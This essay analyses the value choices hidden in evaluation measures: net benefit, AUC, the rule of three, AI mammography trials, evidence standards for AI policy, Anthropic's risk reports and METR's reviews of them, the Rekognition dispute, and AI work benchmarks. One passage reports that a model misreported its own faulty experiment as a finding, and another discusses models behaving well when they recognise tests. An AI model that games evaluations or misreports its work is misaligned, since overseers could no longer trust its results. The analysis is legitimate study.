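Doctors face the problem of cut-offs so often that statisticians have built a measure around it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the threshold probability, which is the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment. They take it as a sign of how the patient weighs the two errors, and use it to calculate the net benefit of a test:

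Net benefit = true positives ÷ n − false positives ÷ n × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of people tested. The last fraction is the odds at the threshold, and it converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10 per cent the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease. Test A finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 200 healthy people, while test B finds 70 and wrongly flags 100. Both tests give a fixed yes or no, so these counts stay the same whatever the threshold.

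| Threshold | How much worse a missed case is than a false alarm | Test A | Test B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times | 0.076 | 0.068 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 times | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 times | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.125 |

A net benefit of 0.069 is worth as much as finding 69 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. On the same data, test A is better at a threshold of 5 per cent, and test B is slightly better at 10 per cent. Test A finds ten more cases but also gives 100 more false alarms, so the tests tie when a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of about 9.1 per cent. For someone who fears missed cases enough to act at 2 per cent, treating everyone is better than using either test.

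A tester who declares test A more effective than test B has therefore chosen between these thresholds, perhaps without noticing. The measure still isn't arbitrary, because each threshold gives a definite answer that is the same for everyone who uses it.

### Testing a range of cut-offs

The tester can also avoid picking one threshold. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) acknowledge that weighting errors is subjective and recommend plotting net benefit over every threshold a reasonable person might choose. If one test has the highest net benefit throughout that range, people can accept the result without agreeing on a threshold.

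Their example is the decision to take a biopsy from men who may have aggressive prostate cancer. They plot thresholds up to 20 per cent because they think no doctor or patient would realistically require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. In their hypothetical study, using a blood marker to decide who gets a biopsy is better than giving one to every man only at thresholds above about 11 per cent, so the marker would help some patients and not others. At all thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent, a statistical model does better than the marker and better than giving a biopsy to everyone or to no one. They conclude that using the model would give the best outcomes "independent of individual preference".

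This is one of the better arguments for uncontested neutrality, since it replaces agreement on a single value with agreement on a range, but someone still has to choose the range. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who sets the lower limit at 5 per cent, partly on the grounds that the risk of cancer should be higher than the risk of infection from a biopsy, which is about 4 per cent. Comparing the two risks directly makes sense only if an infection is about as bad as a delayed diagnosis. A patient who thought the delay much worse could reasonably accept a biopsy at a 3 per cent risk of cancer, where the model might no longer be the best option.

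The method also depends on the range being fairly narrow. In a dispute about detaining defendants, one person might require Blackstone's 91 per cent chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime, while another might require only 20 per cent. Few programs will be best across that whole range.

### The area under the curve

Many researchers prefer a summary score that does not require them to choose a cut-off. The most popular is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a tester tries every possible cut-off and plots the share of real cases flagged against the share of other people wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen other person. A program that does no better than chance scores 50 per cent, and a perfect one scores 100. Skeem and Lowenkamp used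 the AUC to compare their algorithms.

The AUC depends only on how a program ranks people, so a program with a high AUC can still do harm. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a patient whose risk is 40 per cent hears it is 4 per cent and turns down a biopsy.

The area can also mislead when two curves cross, meaning one program is better at low cut-offs and the other at high ones. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an earlier warning that an average over all possible costs is "worthless" to people who know which side of the crossing their own costs put them on.

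In 2009 the statistician David Hand made a deeper criticism. As *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) summarises it, the AUC averages a program's performance over a distribution that depends on the program itself. Hand's reasoning has three steps:

1. For any ratio of costs, a program has a best cut-off. Averaging over cut-offs therefore means averaging over ratios of costs.
2. The AUC gives each cut-off a weight that depends on how many people have scores near it.
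3. Programs spread their scores differently, so the AUC weights the ratios differently for each program.

Suppose that 30 per cent of defendants miss their hearings. One calibrated program gives three-quarters of them a score near 10 per cent and the rest a score near 90 per cent. Another gives everyone a score between 20 and 40 per cent. On Hand's analysis, the first program's AUC mostly reflects its performance for people who think failing to flag someone who will miss a hearing is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The second program's AUC reflects ratios between 4 and 1.5. But changing the court's software doesn't change how harmful a missed hearing is, so comparing the two AUCs is like marking two students' answers to the same exam with different weights for the questions.

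Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies one distribution of cost ratios to every program. Someone has to choose that distribution. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) proposed replacing the original choice with a new standard distribution, to suit data in which one outcome is much rarer than the other.

Defenders of the AUC call Hand's distribution unnatural and dispute his assumption that people always choose the best cut-off for their costs. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, link different summary scores to different ways of choosing a cut-off. If users instead flag a fixed share of people, and every share is equally likely, the AUC has the same relation to expected loss for all programs, which removes the inconsistency Hand found.

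The reply shows that the AUC is a coherent measure, but it is still not a neutral one. A court with jail space for 5 per cent of defendants will never flag 60 per cent of them, so an average that treats both shares as equally likely is a poor guide for that court. A researcher can still report the AUC as a description of how well a program ranks people without taking a view on how bad each kind of error is. But once someone relies on the AUC to decide which program to buy, its assumptions about how the program will be used matter.

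### When one system is better on both errors

Grossman and Cormack's result for document search held no matter how much weight recall received, and the cost rule shows why such results are possible. The total cost is C_fn × misses + C_fp × false alarms. If a new system reduces one type of error without increasing the other, it lowers the total for any positive values of C_fn and C_fp. Decision theorists say that the new system dominates the old one. This argument isn't value-free, because it assumes that both errors are bad, but hardly anyone disputes that.

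*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, which come close to dominance. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, an AI system first scored the X-rays for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists made the final decision in both groups.

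The table combines these results with earlier ones from the same trial, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
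| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings.

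The AI group had seven more false positives, so AI does not strictly dominate the standard method, but this hardly matters. On these counts, a person would have to think one false alarm more than ten times as bad as one missed cancer to prefer the standard method. Allowing for chance makes little difference. At the unfavourable ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals, AI would find about 24 more cancers but also cause 84 more false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer at least four times as bad as a false alarm would still choose AI. People with different priorities, such as a patients' group and a hospital accountant, could accept that conclusion.

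In Denmark's national programme, AI did better on both errors. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. The comparison was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI may explain part of the improvement.

### What the Swedish trial leaves open

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers had decided to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI passed. With a margin of 15 per cent, AI would not have passed on the same data. Someone had to decide how large an increase in missed cancers would be tolerable in return for saving radiologists' time.

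The statistical evidence for the rise in detected cancers is much stronger, but the rise may include overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Treating one exposes a woman to surgery or drugs without benefit, yet it counts as a success in the table. Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, because each harmless cancer adds to the number found. If the 76 extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by a similar number, but they fell by about 11. Some of the others would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, but nobody knows how many would never have caused harm.

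The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The mildest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that often raises worries about overdiagnosis, did not increase. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks this pattern suggests real benefit. But 33 of the extra invasive cancers were the lowest grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial's three analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on both is unknown.

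If overdiagnosis were common, the case for AI would depend on how many women it is acceptable to treat needlessly to help one. Women and their doctors give different answers to that question, and the argument from dominance would no longer be enough to decide whether to use AI.

Some groups may also face a trade-off that the overall result does not show. Hernström and colleagues found that AI detected more cancers in every age group but produced more false positives among women aged 60 and over. They did not record ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the result holds for each ethnic group. The trial does not cover other possible harms, such as loss of skill. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found growths fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. This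 comparison cannot show that AI was the cause, but a hospital worried about losing skills still has a reason to hesitate that is not in the table of errors.

Dominance also depends on how people use the software. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models a programme in which AI works alone. This strategy missed the fewest cancers, 85 against 144, but produced many more false positives, 4,097 in all. It would cost about 18,700 Singapore dollars for each extra year of healthy life, and a health ministry would have to decide whether that was worth paying.

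Within a single program, one cut-off almost never dominates another, because moving the cut-off usually trades one kind of error for the other. The Swedish researchers could show that their arrangement was better than the old one without saying how many false alarms finding a cancer is worth. But to decide whether the program should also send women with a score of 9 to a second radiologist, they would have to weigh any extra cancers found against the extra readings and false alarms.

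## How much evidence is enough

A cut-off applies to each defendant separately, while a standard of evidence applies to a claim about the whole system, such as "this software wrongly flags fewer than 2 per cent of people". A court could reasonably be lax about one and strict about the other. It might send reminders to anyone with a 10 per cent risk of missing a hearing, because a needless text does little harm, and still require strong evidence that the software never texts details of a criminal charge to a stranger.

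### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the court worries about a rare fault in which the software gives one defendant's score to another defendant with the same name. The supplier runs a number of independent tests, n, and sees no mix-ups. That doesn't prove that mix-ups never happen, but a shortcut called the rule of three shows how common they could still be:

1. Let p be the chance of a mix-up in any one test. The chance of getting through all n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.
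2. Find the value of p that would make a clean run unlikely. For 95 per cent confidence, that is the value at which a clean run has only a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A run of 300 tests without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent or higher, 300 tests would produce a failure at least 95 per cent of the time. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 1 per cent claim from 300 to about 475.

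| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

People will get the same numbers from these calculations whatever their politics, but the court has to choose a row and a column. If it holds 20,000 hearings a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means 200 mix-ups, and 1 in 10,000 means two. Those two mix-ups would be a nuisance if they only misdirected reminders, but a scandal if they put people in jail because of someone else's score.

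The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the supplier made its 300 tests by rewording ten cases, and the software handles every version of a case in the same way, the supplier has in effect run only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Whether the tests are independent is a question of fact, though the court may need an expert to answer it.

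### The default while evidence is missing

Even if the court ran the software on every hearing without acting on the scores, it would need 18 months to collect 30,000 cases. Leaving the work to its clerks in the meantime is also risky, though it seems cautious, because clerks confuse people with the same name too, and perhaps nobody has ever tested them. If they mix up one defendant in 500, they will make 60 mix-ups during the wait, and the software might have caused fewer or many more.

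Medical research has a convention for deciding how much evidence is enough. Doctors usually keep the old treatment unless a trial shows that the new one is better. Researchers allow a 5 per cent chance of switching when the new treatment is no better, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of failing to switch when it is better. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski objects that statistical theory gives no reason to tolerate one error more than the other, and that the convention ignores how much harm each error does. He would multiply the probability of an error by the size of the loss. By that measure, a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 years of healthy life (an expected loss of 5 years) is worse than a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 years (an expected loss of 2 years).

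A fixed convention for error rates prevents a company from looking at the data and then choosing the rates that let its product pass. Because nobody designed the convention for the case at hand, it is impartial between companies, but it still favours whatever people were doing before.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same problem when they consider regulating AI before they know how dangerous it is. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding very strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to disclose. Harms that are simple to measure or have happened before are also easier to study, so a new or diffuse harm can look unproven mainly because nobody has been able to study it. Casper and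 colleagues note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay action. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and list 15 regulatory goals that would help.

Their best point is that the evidence needed to justify a rule may not exist until a rule requires someone to collect it. Their historical examples are less persuasive. Strong evidence already showed by the mid-1960s that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco case mostly shows an industry refusing to accept good evidence. Both examples also involve risks that turned out to be real. To find out whether a high standard of evidence does more harm than good, we would also have to count the false alarms it kept governments from acting on.

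In the 2025 *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues defended evidence-based policy. They want scientific understanding to inform policy and policy to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting independent researchers who look for faults. The best argument for their position is that a government that does not know how a harm arises can't tell whether a rule will reduce it or only burden useful products.

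The two groups are closer than the titles of their articles suggest, since both want governments to make companies reveal more. A disclosure rule does little damage if the feared harm turns out not to exist, so modest evidence is enough to justify it. It is harder to decide whether a government should restrict what companies may build while the evidence is still coming in. That depends partly on how bad needless restrictions would be compared with an avoidable disaster, and people who agree about all the existing evidence can disagree about that. Douglas described this choice in her work on dioxin.

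Companies also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a policy on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the third version of this policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. More evidence about a particular model would not resolve this dispute, because the two men disagree about what the company should do when it lacks evidence.

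### METR's review of a claim that risk was low

Developers cannot rely on the rule of three for the worst outcomes. Supporting a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of catastrophe would take three million tests without a failure, and nobody can run realistic tests in which a failure would be a real catastrophe. Developers therefore have to argue from indirect evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that the company had previously rated this risk "very low".

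One of the argument's eight main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that appears throughout its behaviour and that Anthropic has not discovered. Four supporting claims cover the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models in question, and its tests of how they behave. Anthropic uses weaker terms, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", for what each of these claims supports.

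Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they do not fail together. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30 per cent of the time (an invented figure). If the checks are independent, all four will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, but if they share a weakness, that could rise to as much as 30 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could pass more than one check for that same reason.

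METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". It was not a legally required audit, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing.

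Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

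These findings are compatible, because how likely something is and how much a piece of evidence adds are different questions. Suppose that one reader is already 95 per cent sure that the risk is low and another is only 60 per cent sure. Both think that Anthropic's methods would give a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time if the risk were low, and 70 per cent of the time if it were high. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring report should make the first reader about 96 per cent sure and the second about 66 per cent sure. The first reader can agree with the conclusion and still think that the report does little to support it. If the methods would give a reassuring result only 5 per cent of the time when the risk was high, the same report should make the first reader more than 99 per cent sure and the second about 96 per cent sure. Evidence of that quality could persuade people who began with doubts,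 which is what evidential criteria are supposed to do.

Jurkovic and colleagues disagree with Anthropic partly about a factual question, how well the company's methods detect problems, and partly about how much evidence is enough. Anthropic said that the risk was low, and could fairly reply that it never claimed to have confidently ruled out misalignment. Whether "probably low" is good enough depends on how bad a mistake would be and who would suffer from it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that a catastrophe would harm outside scientists, who have much less to gain from fast progress than a company's employees do. She expects that an industry that listened to outsiders would adopt standards with "very different tradeoffs between safety and speed". If she is right, the standard of evidence is a contested value choice, though she is predicting the effect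 of listening to outsiders rather than reporting what they think.

In another review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident. The rule of three also infers low risk from an absence of incidents, and the same limits apply here. Weeks of ordinary use are reassuring only if people would have noticed sabotage and the model had opportunities for sabotage similar to those it will have later.

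In May 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." By November, METR's reviewers had more access. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

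Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that companies' claims about such risks are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views, which would bring this kind of review closer to declared neutrality. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so readers who saw it might still have disagreed about the risk.

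### When the data leave a range of possibilities

Further testing narrows the range given by the rule of three, but it cannot remove every uncertainty. Economists call a quantity partially identified if the data and credible assumptions can only narrow it to a range, however much more data of the same kind they collect.

Missing records are a common reason why even a very large trial can't show whether a new system is better than the old one. Suppose that 80 per cent of defendants attend their hearings under the court's present system. The court tries the reminder software on a very large number of cases, and in every 100, 74 defendants attend, 10 don't, and the records of the other 16 are lost. The attendance rate with the software could then be anywhere from 74 per cent, if none of those 16 attended, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. Doubling the size of the trial would also double the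 number of lost records, so the range would still be 16 points wide.

The court could narrow the range by assuming that people in the lost cases attended as often as everyone else. The rate would then be 74 out of 84, or 88 per cent, and the software would be clearly better. But clerks may be more likely to lose a file when nobody turns up. Manski calls the general problem the law of decreasing credibility: stronger assumptions give more definite conclusions, but people have less reason to believe them.

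Betz would have the tester report the range from 74 to 90 per cent, which is a well-hedged claim. The court still has to decide what to do. Jeffrey's method doesn't help unless somebody can supply probabilities for the values in the range. Manski describes three rules that a decision-maker could use:

- Maximin: choose the option whose worst possible result is best.
- Minimax regret: for each possible state of the world, compare an option's result with the best result available in that state. The difference is the option's regret. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
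- Expected utility: assign a probability to each state and choose the option with the highest average result, as in Jeffrey's vaccine example.

The table applies them to the court, which can also use the software in half its courtrooms. The last column treats the two extreme cases as equally likely.

| | Attendance if no one in the lost cases attended | Attendance if everyone did | Worst result | Largest regret | Average result |
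|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 80% | 80% | **80%** | 10 points | 80% |
| Use the software in half the courtrooms | 77% | 85% | 77% | **5 points** | 81% |
| Use it everywhere | 74% | 90% | 74% | 6 points | **82%** |

Each rule leads to a different choice. Maximin favours keeping the present system, minimax regret favours using the software in half the courtrooms, and expected utility favours using it everywhere. If the court could choose any share of courtrooms, minimax regret would favour 62.5 per cent, because the largest possible regret is then 3.75 points whether the software turns out better or worse.

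In this example, people accept the same data and all want more people to attend, but they disagree about what to do because they want to deal with uncertainty differently. Someone who has to answer for a fall in attendance may prefer maximin, while someone who would regret a missed opportunity as much as a fall may prefer minimax regret. Others may reject the compromise because whether defendants get a reminder would depend on their courtroom, an objection that has nothing to do with attendance.

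Maximin doesn't always favour the status quo, though it is often associated with caution about new technology. Which option it favours depends on which possibilities are considered. If the present system might also break down, with attendance falling to 70 per cent, maximin would favour the software.

Defenders of neutrality can point out that the court may not need to choose a rule. People who prefer different rules can still agree that the software is better if more than six of the 16 defendants in the lost cases attended. The court could telephone the defendants to find out. If it found that at least seven had attended, the worst possible rate with the software would be 81 per cent. Using it everywhere would then dominate the other options, and all three rules would recommend it. This is a good reason to look for better evidence before arguing about decision rules, but it doesn't help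 when nobody can recover the missing facts.

Jeffrey pointed out in 1956 that a decision-maker need not accept one hypothesis and reject the others, though Manski claims that philosophers of science have not recognised this. Manski adds a way to proceed without probabilities. He thinks it clearly separates society's job of deciding what counts as a good result from researchers' job of working out which states of the world are possible. But the choice between maximin, minimax regret and expected utility doesn't clearly belong to either job. He accepts that when no option dominates, the most anyone can say for a choice is that it is reasonable. A statistician who recommends one of the court's three options has therefore chosen a decision rule, even if the recommendation doesn't mention it.

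## Competence: who is qualified and by what test

A court with good evidence about its software still depends on operators to enter the right records, choose the settings and notice when a score makes no sense. The IEEE competence principle is about these operators, whereas philosophers of trust and benchmark researchers usually use "competence" to mean how well the system itself does a task.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Patients rely on a doctor because she went to medical school, but to trust her they must also expect her to act in their interest, which is an explicitly moral expectation. If any part of trust is neutral, it should be reliance on competence, which seems to need only facts about training and results. But testing the competence of a clerk or a program requires someone to define the task, choose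 a comparison, set a pass mark and name an examiner.

### Examining the operators

The IEEE committee found that people who operate AI in legal systems face no accreditation standards like those for pilots and surgeons. Police officers, prison staff and lawyers mostly judge their own competence, so a lawyer who knows little about statistics may overestimate how well a document search worked and stop looking too soon.

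A clerk using the court's software could be asked to copy scores accurately or to spot wrong ones, and may be good at one task and bad at the other. How competent she looks also depends on the comparison. If she overrides correct scores as often as her colleagues do, she looks competent compared with them, but not compared with the software running without a clerk.

The committee says the requirements for operators should vary with "what is at stake". It expects less of people who use AI to draft contracts than of those who use it to assess flight risk. Hardly anyone would reverse that order, but the court can't use it to determine how many wrong scores a clerk may miss and still pass.

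The competence principle leaves the requirements to a system's creators, which gives suppliers mixed incentives. Suppliers can attract more customers with easy requirements, but strict ones let them blame the customer when something goes wrong. The committee tries to limit these incentives by asking creators to consult legal professionals and publish their policies. It also wants people whose legal outcomes depend on AI to be able to appeal to "a competent human being", but someone has to decide who is competent to hear the appeal.

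### Amazon, the ACLU and the 99 per cent setting

The committee illustrates competence with a dispute over Amazon's face-matching program, Rekognition. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wanted Congress to suspend police use of face recognition, published a test of the program. In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) explains that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for the face of every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested.

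Axios' *Why it matters* (2018) puts the number of members at 535, so about one search in 19 produced a false match. The error rate per comparison was much lower. Each search compared one face with 25,000 others, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons, and only one in roughly 480,000 produced a false match. A competent officer needs to understand both figures. At the same rate per comparison, a database ten times as large would produce about ten times as many false matches.

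The ACLU had used the default setting, under which Rekognition reports a match if two faces are at least 80 per cent similar. Amazon replied that 80 per cent was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs" and the like, but that police should use 99 per cent (The Washington Times, 2018). The IEEE committee concluded that a police force that used the program as the ACLU did would "in most legitimate use cases" be using it incompetently. It also blamed Amazon for failing to state its guidance prominently.

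The committee justifies the higher setting by saying that false positives do more harm in policing. That judgement about harm could not come from the ACLU's test. The test couldn't even show how many genuine matches the higher setting would miss, because the ACLU reported no genuine matches for the program to find.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a police force runs 1,000 searches:

| | Setting at 80% | Setting at 99% |
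|---|---|---|
| Genuine matches found | 130 | 100 |
| False matches | 65 | 5 |

The lower setting finds 30 more people but adds 60 false matches, so it is the better choice if missing a genuine match is more than twice as bad as making a false one. A detective looking for a kidnapped child might gladly check two wrong photographs to find one right one. If each match leads straight to an arrest for shoplifting, the same detective, with the same skill, should use the 99 per cent setting.

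Amazon's other defence makes the lower setting look better. In a statement quoted by Axios, the company said police should use the results "to review and consider options using their judgement". If officers reliably discard wrong matches, a false match wastes only a few minutes and there is less need for a strict setting. Snow doubts that review is so harmless, because an officer may learn from a match that someone was once arrested for carrying a concealed weapon, and be biased before they meet. An experiment could measure how often officers reject wrong matches, and the result might change which setting is best even if nobody's values change.

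The committee could reply that its judgement about false matches is widely shared, and to some extent it is. Amazon was selling the program to police and the ACLU was campaigning against those sales, but neither defended an 80 per cent confidence threshold for ordinary police work. Few people would support a police force that made arrests based on matches at that threshold.

The agreement doesn't cover the rest of the verdict, though, and it is no reason to choose 99 per cent over 97 or 99.9. According to BuzzFeed News, Amazon also said in its reply to the test that the program is used to fight human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families. In those cases a missed match may well be worse than a false one. The committee's word "most" allows for them, but by writing "legitimate" the committee assumes an answer to whether police should use the program yet, which the two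 sides dispute. The ACLU wanted a moratorium, so it would object even if an officer followed Amazon's guidance perfectly.

A single setting also doesn't address who bears the errors. Snow reports that nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. Members of colour were therefore about two and a half times as likely as other members to be wrongly matched, though 28 cases are too few for a precise estimate. A higher setting might reduce false matches for everyone without changing this ratio. Whoever writes the exam has to decide whether a competent operator must check for this disparity.

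### Examining the systems

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models in two ways. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and it also gives models work that its own staff do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models on the staff work against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six met the standard on any task.

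In an October round of this test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models did 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that 100 per cent would mean Epoch could safely automate the task, and that 65 per cent is still a failure. They add that a model may earn its points on the easier items. How much a 17-point gap matters therefore depends on how someone plans to use the model. The better model may save a lot of time for an editor who will correct every draft, but neither is good enough for an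 employer who wants to publish the work unread.

Two of the October failures show how much the grading depends on shared standards. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, ran an experiment that gave other models too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Any scientist, whatever their politics, would call that a mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart that Epoch found too cluttered to communicate well. Epoch is probably right, but some clients like a chart with everything on it and might have passed the model and rejected a simpler design.

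The index avoids this dependence on one employer's taste. But Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. A high score therefore reflects success on well-defined problems more than judgement about what to do when nobody has defined the problem. Someone also has to decide which benchmarks to include. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on the index overall and set a record in mathematics, but scored 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering. An index with more software engineering benchmarks might have ranked Fable first.

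The index has no pass mark either, so it can rank models but can't show whether the best one is good enough. Epoch's work test has a pass mark, and changing it changes the result. According to Hong, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but not that of an employee. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher counted a task as complete if he would want to use the result himself.

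The choice of tasks also affects the headline result that no model passed any task. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes sense in a test meant to track what they can't yet do, but it will always make them look less competent at the whole job than they are. The graders were also judging whether AI could replace people like themselves, which is a reason to want outside graders. However, Epoch's decision to partly automate chart-making suggests that it is willing to pass a model that does well.

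Other examiners have made different choices. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems freelance projects, such as animation and architecture, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money and deliberately left out government. They argue in *GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this benchmark, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), although it had trailed Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work.

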